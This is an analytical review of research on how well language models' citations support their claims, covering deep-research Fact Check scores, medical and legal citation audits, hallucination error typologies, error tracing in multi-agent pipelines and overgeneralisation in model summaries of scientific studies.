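Links from all 11 frontier models worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the models' Fact Check scores ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who only checks that a link opens and the page looks relevant would therefore miss most of the failures. The three open-source models produced valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

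The paper's own introduction appears to cite a source that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. It credits *CiteAudit* with finding that commercial models invent 11% to 57% of their citations. But *CiteAudit* measures how well checkers detect invented references, not how often models invent them, and its current version does not give that range, which matches Naser's figures.

The Fact Check percentages depend heavily on how Onweller and colleagues set up the test. A claim that needs two sources can fail against each one, and backward attribution may link a source to sentences it was never meant to support. The Fact Check judge may also have seen only part of each page. The Relevant Content judge received pages cut to 5,000 characters. The paper gives no limit for Fact Check, but in its outline of the procedure both judges receive the same page content. If the cut applied to both, some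 claims failed only because their evidence came later on the page. All three problems would make the scores too low, while accepting claims that are merely "consistent" with a page would make them too high.

Onweller and colleagues calibrated the Fact Check judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but do not report how often it was right. Even if they had found it right 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 8 to 11 points either way. They also report using 130 questions, but the models' success rates (83.3%, 96.7% and 16.7%, for example) are possible only with 30 questions or a multiple of 30. Small differences between models in the table therefore mean little. The large gap between relevance and support is more credible, though its exact size is uncertain.

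### More searching and less support

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues changed the maximum number of tool calls, which are single actions such as running a search. They did this for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, Fact Check | Claude Opus 4.6, Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
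| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues summarise this as an average drop of about 42%. The figure is in percentage points and is the average of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers conclude that the models could still find suitable pages but were overloaded with information and mixed up the facts when they had to combine many of them.

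The scores at two calls may be based on very few claims. The paper gives no counts, but 78.6% would match 11 out of 14, and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. Without those scores the drop is smaller, but both models still score lower at 150 calls than at 10. More searching probably also led to longer reports, in which each citation may have had to cover more sentences. The experiment can't separate that effect from overload.

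In Chaganti's experiment, support rose when a small model saw more of each source. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Onweller and colleagues, who varied the number of searches, not the amount of text from each source. Reading more of each page could improve citations even if collecting more pages makes them worse.

### Medicine, law and human scholars

The same kind of failure occurs in medicine, where it can do harm. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, present SourceCheckup, which divides medical answers into statements and checks them against the cited pages. They used it to test seven models on 800 questions, checking about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did better than most,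 but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers were not fully supported.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Lawyers need both a correct statement of the law and an authority they can cite for it, so the study judged the two separately. An answer is "misgrounded" if it cites a source that does not support the key proposition it is cited for, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing for a key proposition. The study counts an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, so a correct statement of the law is a hallucination if it cites the wrong case, but not if it cites nothing. By this definition, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they searched databases of real legal documents.

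Human scholars also cite sources that don't support their statements. In medical research, studies of "quotation accuracy" check whether a reference supports the statement that cites it, even if the statement doesn't quote it word for word. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are inaccurate and that 8.0% contain a major error. They found no significant improvement over the years.

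These human rates are lower than most of the rates for models. They are a better baseline than zero, but the comparison is loose. People judged the human citations, which were usually in published, peer-reviewed articles. In the studies of web answers, language models made most of the judgments and counted missing details that a human reviewer might have excused.

### Right answers with incomplete citations

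When a citation check fails, the answer may be wrong, or only the citation may be. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish these cases in *Citation Failure in LLMs*. In their example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document [2] states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document [4] reports a coup there on 28 March 2004.

- If the model answers "1960", no combination of the documents supports it. Buchmann and Gurevych call this response failure.
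- If it answers "28 March 2004" and cites [2] and [4], both the answer and its citations are right.
- If it gives the same date but cites [3] and [4], the answer is right and the evidence is incomplete. They call this citation failure.

A wrong answer that fails the check has to change, but a right answer can also fail because its citations are incomplete, and then it only needs another source. A reader who sees only that the check failed might throw away a useful answer.

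Buchmann and Gurevych measured citation failure on its own by using questions whose answers and necessary supporting documents they already knew. Each question came with about 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. They calculated what share of the necessary documents a model cited, counting only the questions it had answered correctly. This avoids using a verifier, which may make mistakes.

When one document was enough, nearly all models with at least three billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. They did worse on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require a chain of two to four facts. GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the needed documents, GPT-5 Mini 80.5% and Llama-3.3-70B 49.1%. Most models cited too few documents, usually including the one that contained the answer but leaving out those that established earlier steps, such as the one that identifies Kinshasa as the capital.

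The citation scores would have been lower if they had included wrong answers. Qwen3-32B cited 76.1% of the needed documents when it answered correctly but 62.5% across all questions. A low citation score may therefore partly reflect wrong answers.

The benchmark requires a citation for every link in the chain, even one that most readers already know. Many people would accept document [4] alone as support for the date because they know that Kinshasa is the capital. Strict and lenient verifiers disagree about whether to allow such background knowledge, and some of the citation failures would disappear under a lenient standard.

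A cited source can also support a claim without being the source that the answer most needed. Chaganti had a small model write briefs on the subjects of 63 research papers and treated the works that each paper cited as the correct sources. The model cited 60% of those works when it received them and 40% when it had to rely on a search program. But with 1,500 characters from each source, 58% of its cited claims had support in both cases. The model represented the wrong sources as faithfully as the right ones, so a check for support would not have revealed that it cited fewer of the right ones when it had to search.

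### Where the errors enter a report

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. A searcher finds pages and condenses them, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator directs the others and assembles the final report. A fact can lose its source at any step. Checking only the finished report against the original pages can reveal an error, but not which step introduced it.

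Hirsch and colleagues therefore test each agent against the material it received from the others. For a sentence that an agent wrote, a language model (GPT-5 mini) goes through five steps:

1. It finds all the parts of the agent's input that support the sentence and checks whether they support it fully.
2. It identifies the citations attached to each of those parts.
3. It removes the parts that have no citation and checks whether the rest still support the sentence.
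4. It identifies the citations attached to the sentence itself.
5. It keeps only the parts whose citations also appear with the sentence, and checks support once more.

The point at which a sentence fails determines the type of error. Suppose the researcher's notes on drug X read: "Drug X was tested in 240 adults over 65 [1]. Drug Y costs $40 a month [2]. Doctors now prescribe drug X widely." The orchestrator could then make any of these errors:

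| Orchestrator's sentence | Type of error |
|---|---|
| "Drug X was tested in 400 adults over 65 [1]." | Hallucination: the notes do not support the number. |
| "Doctors now prescribe drug X widely [1]." | Uncited input reliance: the notes contain the statement but give no source for it. |
| "Drug X was tested in 240 adults over 65." | Uncited output: the notes have a citation, but the sentence has none. |
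| "Drug X was tested in 240 adults over 65, and drug Y costs $40 a month [1]." | Insufficient citations: the sentence also needs [2]. |

"Hallucination" here means that the agent's input does not fully support the sentence. The test assumes the input is correct. If the researcher had invented the figure of 240 adults, the orchestrator could repeat it without making an error of its own.

Hirsch and colleagues trace a faulty sentence in the final report by starting with the agent that wrote it. If they find no error there, they move back to whichever agent supplied the information, and continue until they find an error or reach an original page. They applied this method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. In the finished reports, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

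In AI-Q, 84.7% of the final errors arose at the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors. Yet the orchestrator made fewer mistakes in its own work than the agents that supplied it with notes and summaries:

| AI-Q agent | Sentences with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
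| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |

The contrast exists partly because many of the researcher's sentences never reach the final report. The tracing method also contributes, because it starts at the last step and stops at the first error it finds. A sentence that both the researcher and the orchestrator got wrong therefore counts only against the orchestrator. The 84.7% is the share of errors found at the last step, and fixing the orchestrator alone might not remove them all.

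Of the other two systems, MS-Agent sometimes cited the numbers of internal notes in its final reports instead of the original sources, so readers could not follow the citations. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model throughout, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often cited a real source for a precise statistic it had invented.

Hirsch and colleagues compared their method with human judgments on 50 sentences from AI-Q. The method chose the same label as the human annotators, out of six options, for 76% of the sentences. The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other too (Cohen's kappa was 0.71 before a third person settled the disputes). The method is accurate enough to identify the main kinds of error, but a developer shouldn't rely on its label for any single sentence.

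They also tried two changes to AI-Q, separately, on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts copied from the pages instead of the researcher's notes, because only 3.8% of such extracts had a mistake. In the other, they added the line "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's instructions. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the new instruction, and the reports' quality ratings hardly changed. But each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five points could be due to chance. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts, which is somewhat stronger evidence that they help.

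## Kinds of unsupported statement, and which ones a support check can catch

A verifier with two labels returns "not supported" both for an invented statistic and for a sentence that omits the source's "may". Researchers have therefore sorted unsupported statements into types, at first to understand why models produce them and later to compare or train detectors. Their schemes differ in how they classify a lost qualifier or a missing exception, and some have no category for either.

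### Contradictions and additions

Maynez and colleagues separated intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations partly because they suspected different causes. They thought a model might garble the article's content (an intrinsic hallucination) because it represents the article poorly, or add plausible content of its own (an extrinsic one) because it ignores the article. Extrinsic hallucinations were much more common, appearing in 63% to 72% of the summaries, depending on the system, compared with 17% to 20% for intrinsic ones.

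Later work often narrows "intrinsic" to mean contradiction, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) does. The original definition was wider. One system called Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", and Maynez and colleagues counted this as intrinsic because the article did not confirm it.

The difference matters for sentence (3) of the drug X answer, which turns a suggestion in source [1] into a fact. The sentence misrepresents material from the source, so it is intrinsic in the original sense. But it does not contradict source [1], which does not rule out that the drug slows kidney disease. Sentence (3) therefore does not fit clearly into a scheme whose only categories are contradictions and additions.

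### FRANK's linguistic types

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, wanted to know which errors automatic metrics catch, and two types were too few for that. They took seven from linguistics and illustrated them with a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the American drug regulator, the FDA, approved in 2019:

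| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb | The FDA rejected the vaccine. |
| Entity | Who or what the sentence is about | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or modality | The FDA approved the vaccine in 2014. |
| Coreference | A pronoun with a wrong or missing referent | "They say", with no mention of who "they" are |
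| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Human trials came before the DNA sequencing. |
| Out of article | The article lacks the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Changing "may cause" to "causes" is a circumstance error because it changes the modality, which is what words such as "may" and "must" express. The typology has no category for omissions, because the annotators judged each sentence of a summary and a missing fact is not in any sentence. Pagnoni and colleagues call their typology complete because only about 1% of errors fell outside it, but that figure covers only errors in what the summaries contained.

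Three annotators examined each of 2,250 summaries, and 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was factual. When all three judged a sentence not factual, 74% agreed with the majority on the type of error.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested which errors a metric catches by removing one group of errors at a time and measuring how far the metric's correlation with human judgments fell. FactCC, a metric based on entailment, did best on relation, entity and circumstance errors but was nearly useless for coreference and link errors. Because the analysis combines the first three types, it doesn't show whether FactCC would detect a missing "may". The metrics' overall correlations with human judgments were weak, at most about 0.3.

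### FaithBench's acceptable hallucinations

FRANK's types describe what is wrong with a sentence. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, instead sorted errors by whether a reader would mind them. Their annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, labelled 660 summaries by 10 models, using three categories for suspect content:

- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, so the label may depend on whom one asks.
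- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that is not benign. It either contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither inferable from it nor true.

These labels depend on whether a statement is true as well as whether the sources support it. If doctors do prescribe drug X widely, sentence (4) might be benign, even though neither source mentions how widely they prescribe it.

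The ranking of models depends on which categories count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the 10 models. When questionable and benign content also counted, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh.

The annotators had trouble agreeing on borderline cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option and benign content counted as consistent. Both figures are from after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

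Automatic detectors performed close to chance, with balanced accuracies from 45% to 58%. Bao and colleagues deliberately chose summaries on which five popular detectors disagreed, so these figures do not estimate ordinary performance. But the selection does not fully explain the low scores, because the MiniCheck models were not among the five and still scored only 50% to 55%.

### Finer schemes

Xu and colleagues defined 11 error types for their *HAD* verifiers, of which four concern factuality and seven concern faithfulness. Three of the faithfulness types describe how a text treats its source: contradiction, baseless information and information omission. Omission counts as an error only if the task requires a complete account of the source, as paraphrasing does but summarising does not. *HAD* has no separate type for overgeneralisation (claiming something about more people, times or conditions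 than the source does) or certainty inflation (stating a claim more confidently than the source does).

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists "overclaim" and "incompleteness" as errors about the world, not about a source. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to a source by checking statements in peer reviews against the paper under review. They started from nine types adapted from Akbar and colleagues (2024), including overgeneralisation and hyperbole as well as more familiar errors in numbers, names and dates. Language models then subdivided the types, and experts checked the result, which has 265 categories and subcategories.

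A scheme developed for human writing may be the best way to classify errors that distort a source without inventing anything. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) uses 800 pairs, each matching a finding in a research paper with a news report or tweet about it. Annotators compare the two versions on causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. A finding counts as misreported if its label on any of these differs between the versions, even if the report only makes the finding sound less certain.

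### The case against a single rate

Despite these schemes, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) find in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that most papers still report a single error rate that doesn't separate kinds of error. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, all but one thought researchers should separate confident errors from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

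Kim and colleagues sort a model's wrong answers by asking the same question in other ways. If the model answers correctly under at least one phrasing or setting, the error is a semantic illusion. If it never answers correctly but expresses doubt at some point, they don't count the error as a hallucination. If it does neither, the error is a confabulation. In their test of two small models, 36% of the wrong answers were confabulations and 2% were cases of expressed uncertainty. When an added instruction invited the models to admit uncertainty, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, a change that a single error rate would not show.

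These models answered from memory, so the types do not describe how a claim relates to a citation. The audit also checked whether papers separate error from doubt, which is narrower than checking whether they break errors down by type. But the objection applies to citation scores too. Two systems can both have a citation recall of 70% even though one invents facts and the other drops qualifiers, and a developer would need to fix them in different ways.

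### Labelling how a claim is supported

Sarkar and colleagues propose dividing supported claims into kinds too. They asked four commercial systems for the revenue of a fictional company whose report gave total revenue of $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, another rounded it to "over $847 million", and another wrote "revenue" instead of "total revenue", which may not be what the user meant. A two-label check would pass all of these answers.

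Sarkar and colleagues would instead label the relation between the source and the claim. If the source is "The cat sat on the mat", the answer "It sat on the mat" is a partial paraphrase. "The cat is able to sit" is a deduction. "An animal sat on the mat" is also a deduction, but it relies on the assumption that a cat is an animal. Other labels include direct quotation and induction (drawing a general conclusion from particular evidence). Readers rarely have time to check every claim, and the labels would show them which ones need the most scrutiny.

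In the drug X example, "7.5% of people on the drug stopped because of dizziness" is a deduction. "Drug X lowers blood pressure" is an induction from 240 people if it is read as a statement about patients in general. A strict verifier would reject the induction, but this scheme could accept it and mark it as a bigger step.

The proposal is a workshop paper, and nobody has yet tested a finished set of labels. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any inference can be said to rest on an unstated assumption, and that too many labels would be hard to apply consistently. FRANK's annotators agreed less on the type of an error than on whether there was one, which suggests that the concern about consistency is justified.

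### What the source entails

We can work out by logic alone which distortions a support check could catch. Suppose a strict check accepts a claim only if the source entails it, not if the source merely makes it likely.

**Certainty.** A strict check should reject "drug X slows kidney disease" if the source states only that "drug X may slow kidney disease", because the source's statement can be true even if the drug turns out not to slow the disease. The check would not catch an answer that understates the evidence. If the source reports that drug X lowered blood pressure in a trial, the answer "drug X may have lowered blood pressure in the trial" would pass, because anything that happened was also possible.

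**Scope.** Dropping a limit from a claim about all or most people makes the claim broader, so the source may not entail it. For example, "Drug X works in all adults over 65" does not entail "Drug X works in all adults", and a strict check should reject this overgeneralisation too. If the claim is only about some people, or about a particular event, dropping a limit just makes it less specific. "Some adults over 65 felt dizzy" entails "some adults felt dizzy". Similarly, sentence (2) follows from the source even though it omits the patients' mild hypertension, because a trial in 240 adults over 65 with mild hypertension is a trial in 240 adults over 65.

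*CondRelBench* (2026), a test of whether models understand conditions, labels a claim that is missing its condition "not enough evidence" and uses "not supported" only for contradictions.

**Omission.** A sentence-by-sentence check can't detect a material omission, which means leaving out something in the source that would change what a reader concludes. Deleting a claim from an answer leaves the other claims just as well supported. To find material omissions, the evaluator has to decide which facts in the source matter, and can then use entailment to check whether the answer contains them.

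**Exceptions.** Whether a check catches a missing exception can depend on how the source is written. "Drug X is safe except in people with kidney failure" does not entail the claim "Drug X is safe". But if the source reads "Drug X is safe. People with kidney failure should not take it", the first sentence is identical to the claim, so a verifier that keeps the best score from any one sentence will accept it. *TriQua* (2026) guards against a similar error when it compares an extracted fact with its source text. Its instructions require the judge to consider the whole text and fail the fact if a condition, hedge or limit anywhere undermines it.

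**Bare general statements.** Linguists call a sentence like "Drug X lowers blood pressure" a generic because it makes a general claim without "all", "most" or "some". One reader may take it to mean that the drug lowered blood pressure on average in the trial, which follows from source [1]. Another may take it to mean that the drug works for patients in general, which doesn't follow from it. Both readings are reasonable, so careful annotators can disagree. The evaluator needs a rule for these cases, such as Do Rosario and Atef's instruction to reject claims that are too broad in scope.

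Applied to the drug X answer, the analysis gives these results:

| Sentence | Distortion | Should a strict check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| (1) "Drug X lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg" | Possible overgeneralisation: the patients, the duration and the comparison with placebo are missing. | Depends on whether the reader takes it as a statement about the trial or about patients in general. |
| (2) "It was tested in 240 adults over 65" | None. The missing hypertension only makes it less specific. | There is nothing to catch. |
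| (3) "It also slows kidney disease" | Certainty inflation: a suggestion has become a fact. | Yes. |
| (4) "Doctors now prescribe it widely" | Addition: neither source mentions it. | Yes. |
| The whole answer | Material omission: the dizziness and the exclusion of people with diabetes are missing. | No, because no sentence is at fault. |

### What real verifiers miss

Verifiers can also miss errors that a strict check should catch. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) trained a small verifier with one billion parameters and categorized its mistakes. The verifier sometimes accepted a claim because it shared words with the source. Sentence (3) could lead to this mistake because "may also slow kidney disease" and "also slows kidney disease" are almost identical. The verifier also rejected supported claims because the source did not state every part explicitly. Larger models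 may make either mistake less often.

*HalluPeer* used a language model to insert errors into real peer reviews. Lin and colleagues scored detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect detection. On single sentences, four specialised verifiers scored between −0.01 and 0.26, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.56. A second test gave models text that already contained an error and asked only for its type. Models without special training were better at naming errors in entities and numbers than at naming hyperbole, for which several scored close to zero on whole reviews. A model could still recognise that an exaggerated sentence lacks support but misname the error.

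Training on such examples helped greatly. The best of the trained models also found all 20 errors that people identified in 1,161 real reviews. But it wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound cases, and because errors were so rare, most of its flags must have been false alarms.

Omissions and overstated certainty are also hard to confirm. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI scribes, which write up medical consultations. A model proposed possible errors in the notes, and a panel checked each one against the transcript. The panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. The rate was similarly low for possibilities written up as definite. Confirming an omission, unlike checking a dose, requires a judgment about what the note should have contained. The model's suggestions may also have been weaker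 for omissions. Either way, a small number of confirmed omissions is poor evidence that omissions are rare.

### One lost qualifier, three kinds of error

The types also overlap, because losing a single qualifier can cause several errors at once. Suppose a source reports that drug X lowered blood pressure "in one 12-week trial", and the answer shortens this to "Drug X lowers blood pressure." The loss can appear as:

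- **wider scope**, because a result for 12 weeks now seems to apply to treatment of any length;
- **higher certainty**, because the result of one trial now reads like an established fact;
- **a gap in the whole answer**, if the answer never mentions that the evidence is a single short trial.

The gap disappears if the next sentence of the answer is "The evidence comes from one 12-week trial." A verifier given only the first sentence may still reject it, even though the whole answer would not mislead a reader.

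Evaluators using different schemes would also classify the lost qualifier differently. It could be a circumstance error in FRANK, overgeneralisation in *HalluPeer*, and baseless information or an omission in *HAD*. It could fall under both generality and certainty in the study of science reporting. Two studies' rates of overgeneralisation may therefore cover different errors.

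## Conclusions made broader than those of the source

A summary can report every number correctly and still overgeneralise a finding, and a reader may then apply the result to patients quite unlike those in the trial. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models overgeneralise when they summarise research. They looked for three changes in wording that tend to make a claim broader, rather than comparing the scope of each claim directly.

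### Three markers of a wider claim

- **From a specific group to a generic.** Peters and Chin-Yee count a statement as a generic only if it is in the present tense. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without the dose, the duration or the comparison.
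- **From past to present tense.** Another abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The abstract describes what happened in one trial, while the summary describes what coffee does in general.
- **From a description to a recommendation.** The authors of a third abstract wrote that their results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in people who already had heart disease. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary, the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for them.

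Peters and Chin-Yee call a text generalised if its conclusions contain at least one generic, present-tense generalisation or recommendation, and restricted if they contain none. They did not assess whether the broader claims were true or were supported by enough evidence.

### What the study counted

The study covers 4,900 summaries by 10 models, the newest from early 2025. Of these, 4,300 summarize abstracts and 600 summarize full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Two researchers classified every text. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, classified 100 of them and agreed well with the others (kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

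Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 (54%) already had generalised conclusions. Only 20 of these were medical abstracts, so the other 88 must have come from the multidisciplinary journals. A summary can't count as broader than its abstract if the abstract is already generalised, so the medical abstracts are the more sensitive test.

Peters and Chin-Yee report two counts. The specific count is the number of generalised summaries whose own abstract was restricted. The overall count is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised abstracts. Summaries can also narrow a claim, and each one that does so cancels out one that widens a claim:

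overall count = summaries that widen − summaries that narrow

Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened the conclusions of 10 and narrowed those of 13, so its summaries were slightly less general than the originals as a group. But someone who reads only one of the 10 broader summaries gets no benefit from the 13 narrower ones. The number of broadened summaries is therefore more relevant than the net difference to whether a reader can rely on a particular summary.

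The newer models produced these results on the 100 medical abstracts. The first three columns of figures are for a plain request to summarise, and the last is for a prompt that asked the model to avoid inaccuracies:

| Model | Widened (specific count) | Narrowed | Overall count | Overall count, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 45 | 60 |
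| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 11 | 4 |

The study's most quoted result is that the worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. This range comes from the overall counts for the first three models in the table. Even 73% understates how consistently LLaMA overgeneralised, because only 80 of the medical abstracts had restricted conclusions that it could widen. With the plain prompt, it widened 71 of those 80.

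None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalised conclusions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because 40 of its summaries had generalised conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5's result of 41 as significant (p = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as not significant (p = 0.064), but neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 they set for this analysis. The evidence of faithfulness is better for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

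Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. With the plain prompt, this conclusion depends on two models, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Only these two had higher overall counts on the medical abstracts than GPT-4 Turbo (30) and LLaMA 2 (31), both from the older group. DeepSeek exceeded those counts only with the other prompts.

### Prompts, temperature and human experts

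Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 across the models (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Telling models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may backfire, much like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The accuracy prompt didn't mention scope, so the result does not show what would happen if a user asked the model to keep the study's population, dose and duration.

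Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chat applications do not let users change the temperature, so this remedy is available mainly to developers.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with human experts, using 100 clinical studies that *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had also summarised. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). These experts were writing for other experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers might generalise more.

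Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If half of the expert summaries had generalised conclusions, 4.85 times the odds would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did. But Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that the chatbots were five times more likely to oversimplify, and the paper itself uses similar wording. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, went further, saying that language models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model given one prompt on medical abstracts, and the study measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate.

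### How well wording stands for scope

Tense and generics are only proxies for scope, and sometimes poor ones. In one of the study's examples of a new generic, the abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated" but kept the patient group and the comparison, so only the tense became broader.

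Tense seems to determine the main counts. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown by marker for the four older models, for every prompt, the number of summaries that broadened their abstract's conclusions equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This makes sense because generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations usually are too. Recommendations contributed little, and the models removed them more often (58 cases) than they added them (40).

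A statement can also be broader than its source without having any of the markers. "Drug X lowered blood pressure in all 120 patients who took it" is in the past tense, has a number and recommends nothing, but it claims an effect in every patient when the source reports an average difference. Conversely, "In this 12-week trial, drug X lowers systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo" is in the present tense but is no broader than the source.

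A later experiment tested whether readers think these wordings differ in scope. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 findings from psychology and medicine, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each did the same task 50 times. Across all groups, findings in the past tense scored 0.36 points lower than generics, so tense had a small effect on perceived scope.

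Changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than laypeople's. Laypeople still took past-tense findings to apply broadly, and Peters and colleagues warn that the past tense may not reliably prevent them from overgeneralising. This weakens Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation that developers make models summarise results in the past tense. A past-tense summary could score well on the markers while lay readers drew much the same conclusion as they would from a generic. However, the participants saw single sentences without context, and they might have generalised less from a summary that also described the patients.

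### Broadening that may be justified

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that models often drop the limits in an abstract's wording but questions whether this is an error. Abstracts are deliberately short and cautious, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean. Researchers generalise much more freely in their discussion sections. The study counts even a reasonable inference as an overgeneralisation if the abstract doesn't state it. Grawitch therefore thinks the results measure how closely a summary follows the text, not whether it distorts the evidence.

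Peters and Chin-Yee had anticipated much of this. They agree that generalising is essential to science, that the public often wants to know what a result means for them, and that generics can make research easier to understand. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original, because the researchers may have held back from a broader claim for lack of evidence. Peters told Live Science that generalisation can seem helpful until one realises that it has changed the meaning of the research.

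That reply is convincing for checking citations. A citation indicates that the claim is in the source, and a model can present a broader conclusion as its own inference. Grawitch's objection is stronger for a lay summary without citations. The study can't show how many of the broader claims were unreasonable, because nobody compared them with the wider evidence.

When the original is the standard, a summary also gets no credit for correcting a source that overgeneralises. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of papers that evaluate AI (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) turn a result about a particular model into a claim about AI as a class. Suppose a study tests only GPT-4o mini and its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A summary that repeats this would count as faithful, while one that reports "GPT-4o mini failed at clinical diagnosis in this study"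 would count as an undergeneralisation, although it describes the evidence better. Peters and Chin-Yee chose this standard deliberately and did not assess whether the originals' own generalisations had enough support.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on models from late 2025 or 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's article as the text, and the models did not reliably produce the generalisations. He acknowledges that this was an informal test on a single article.

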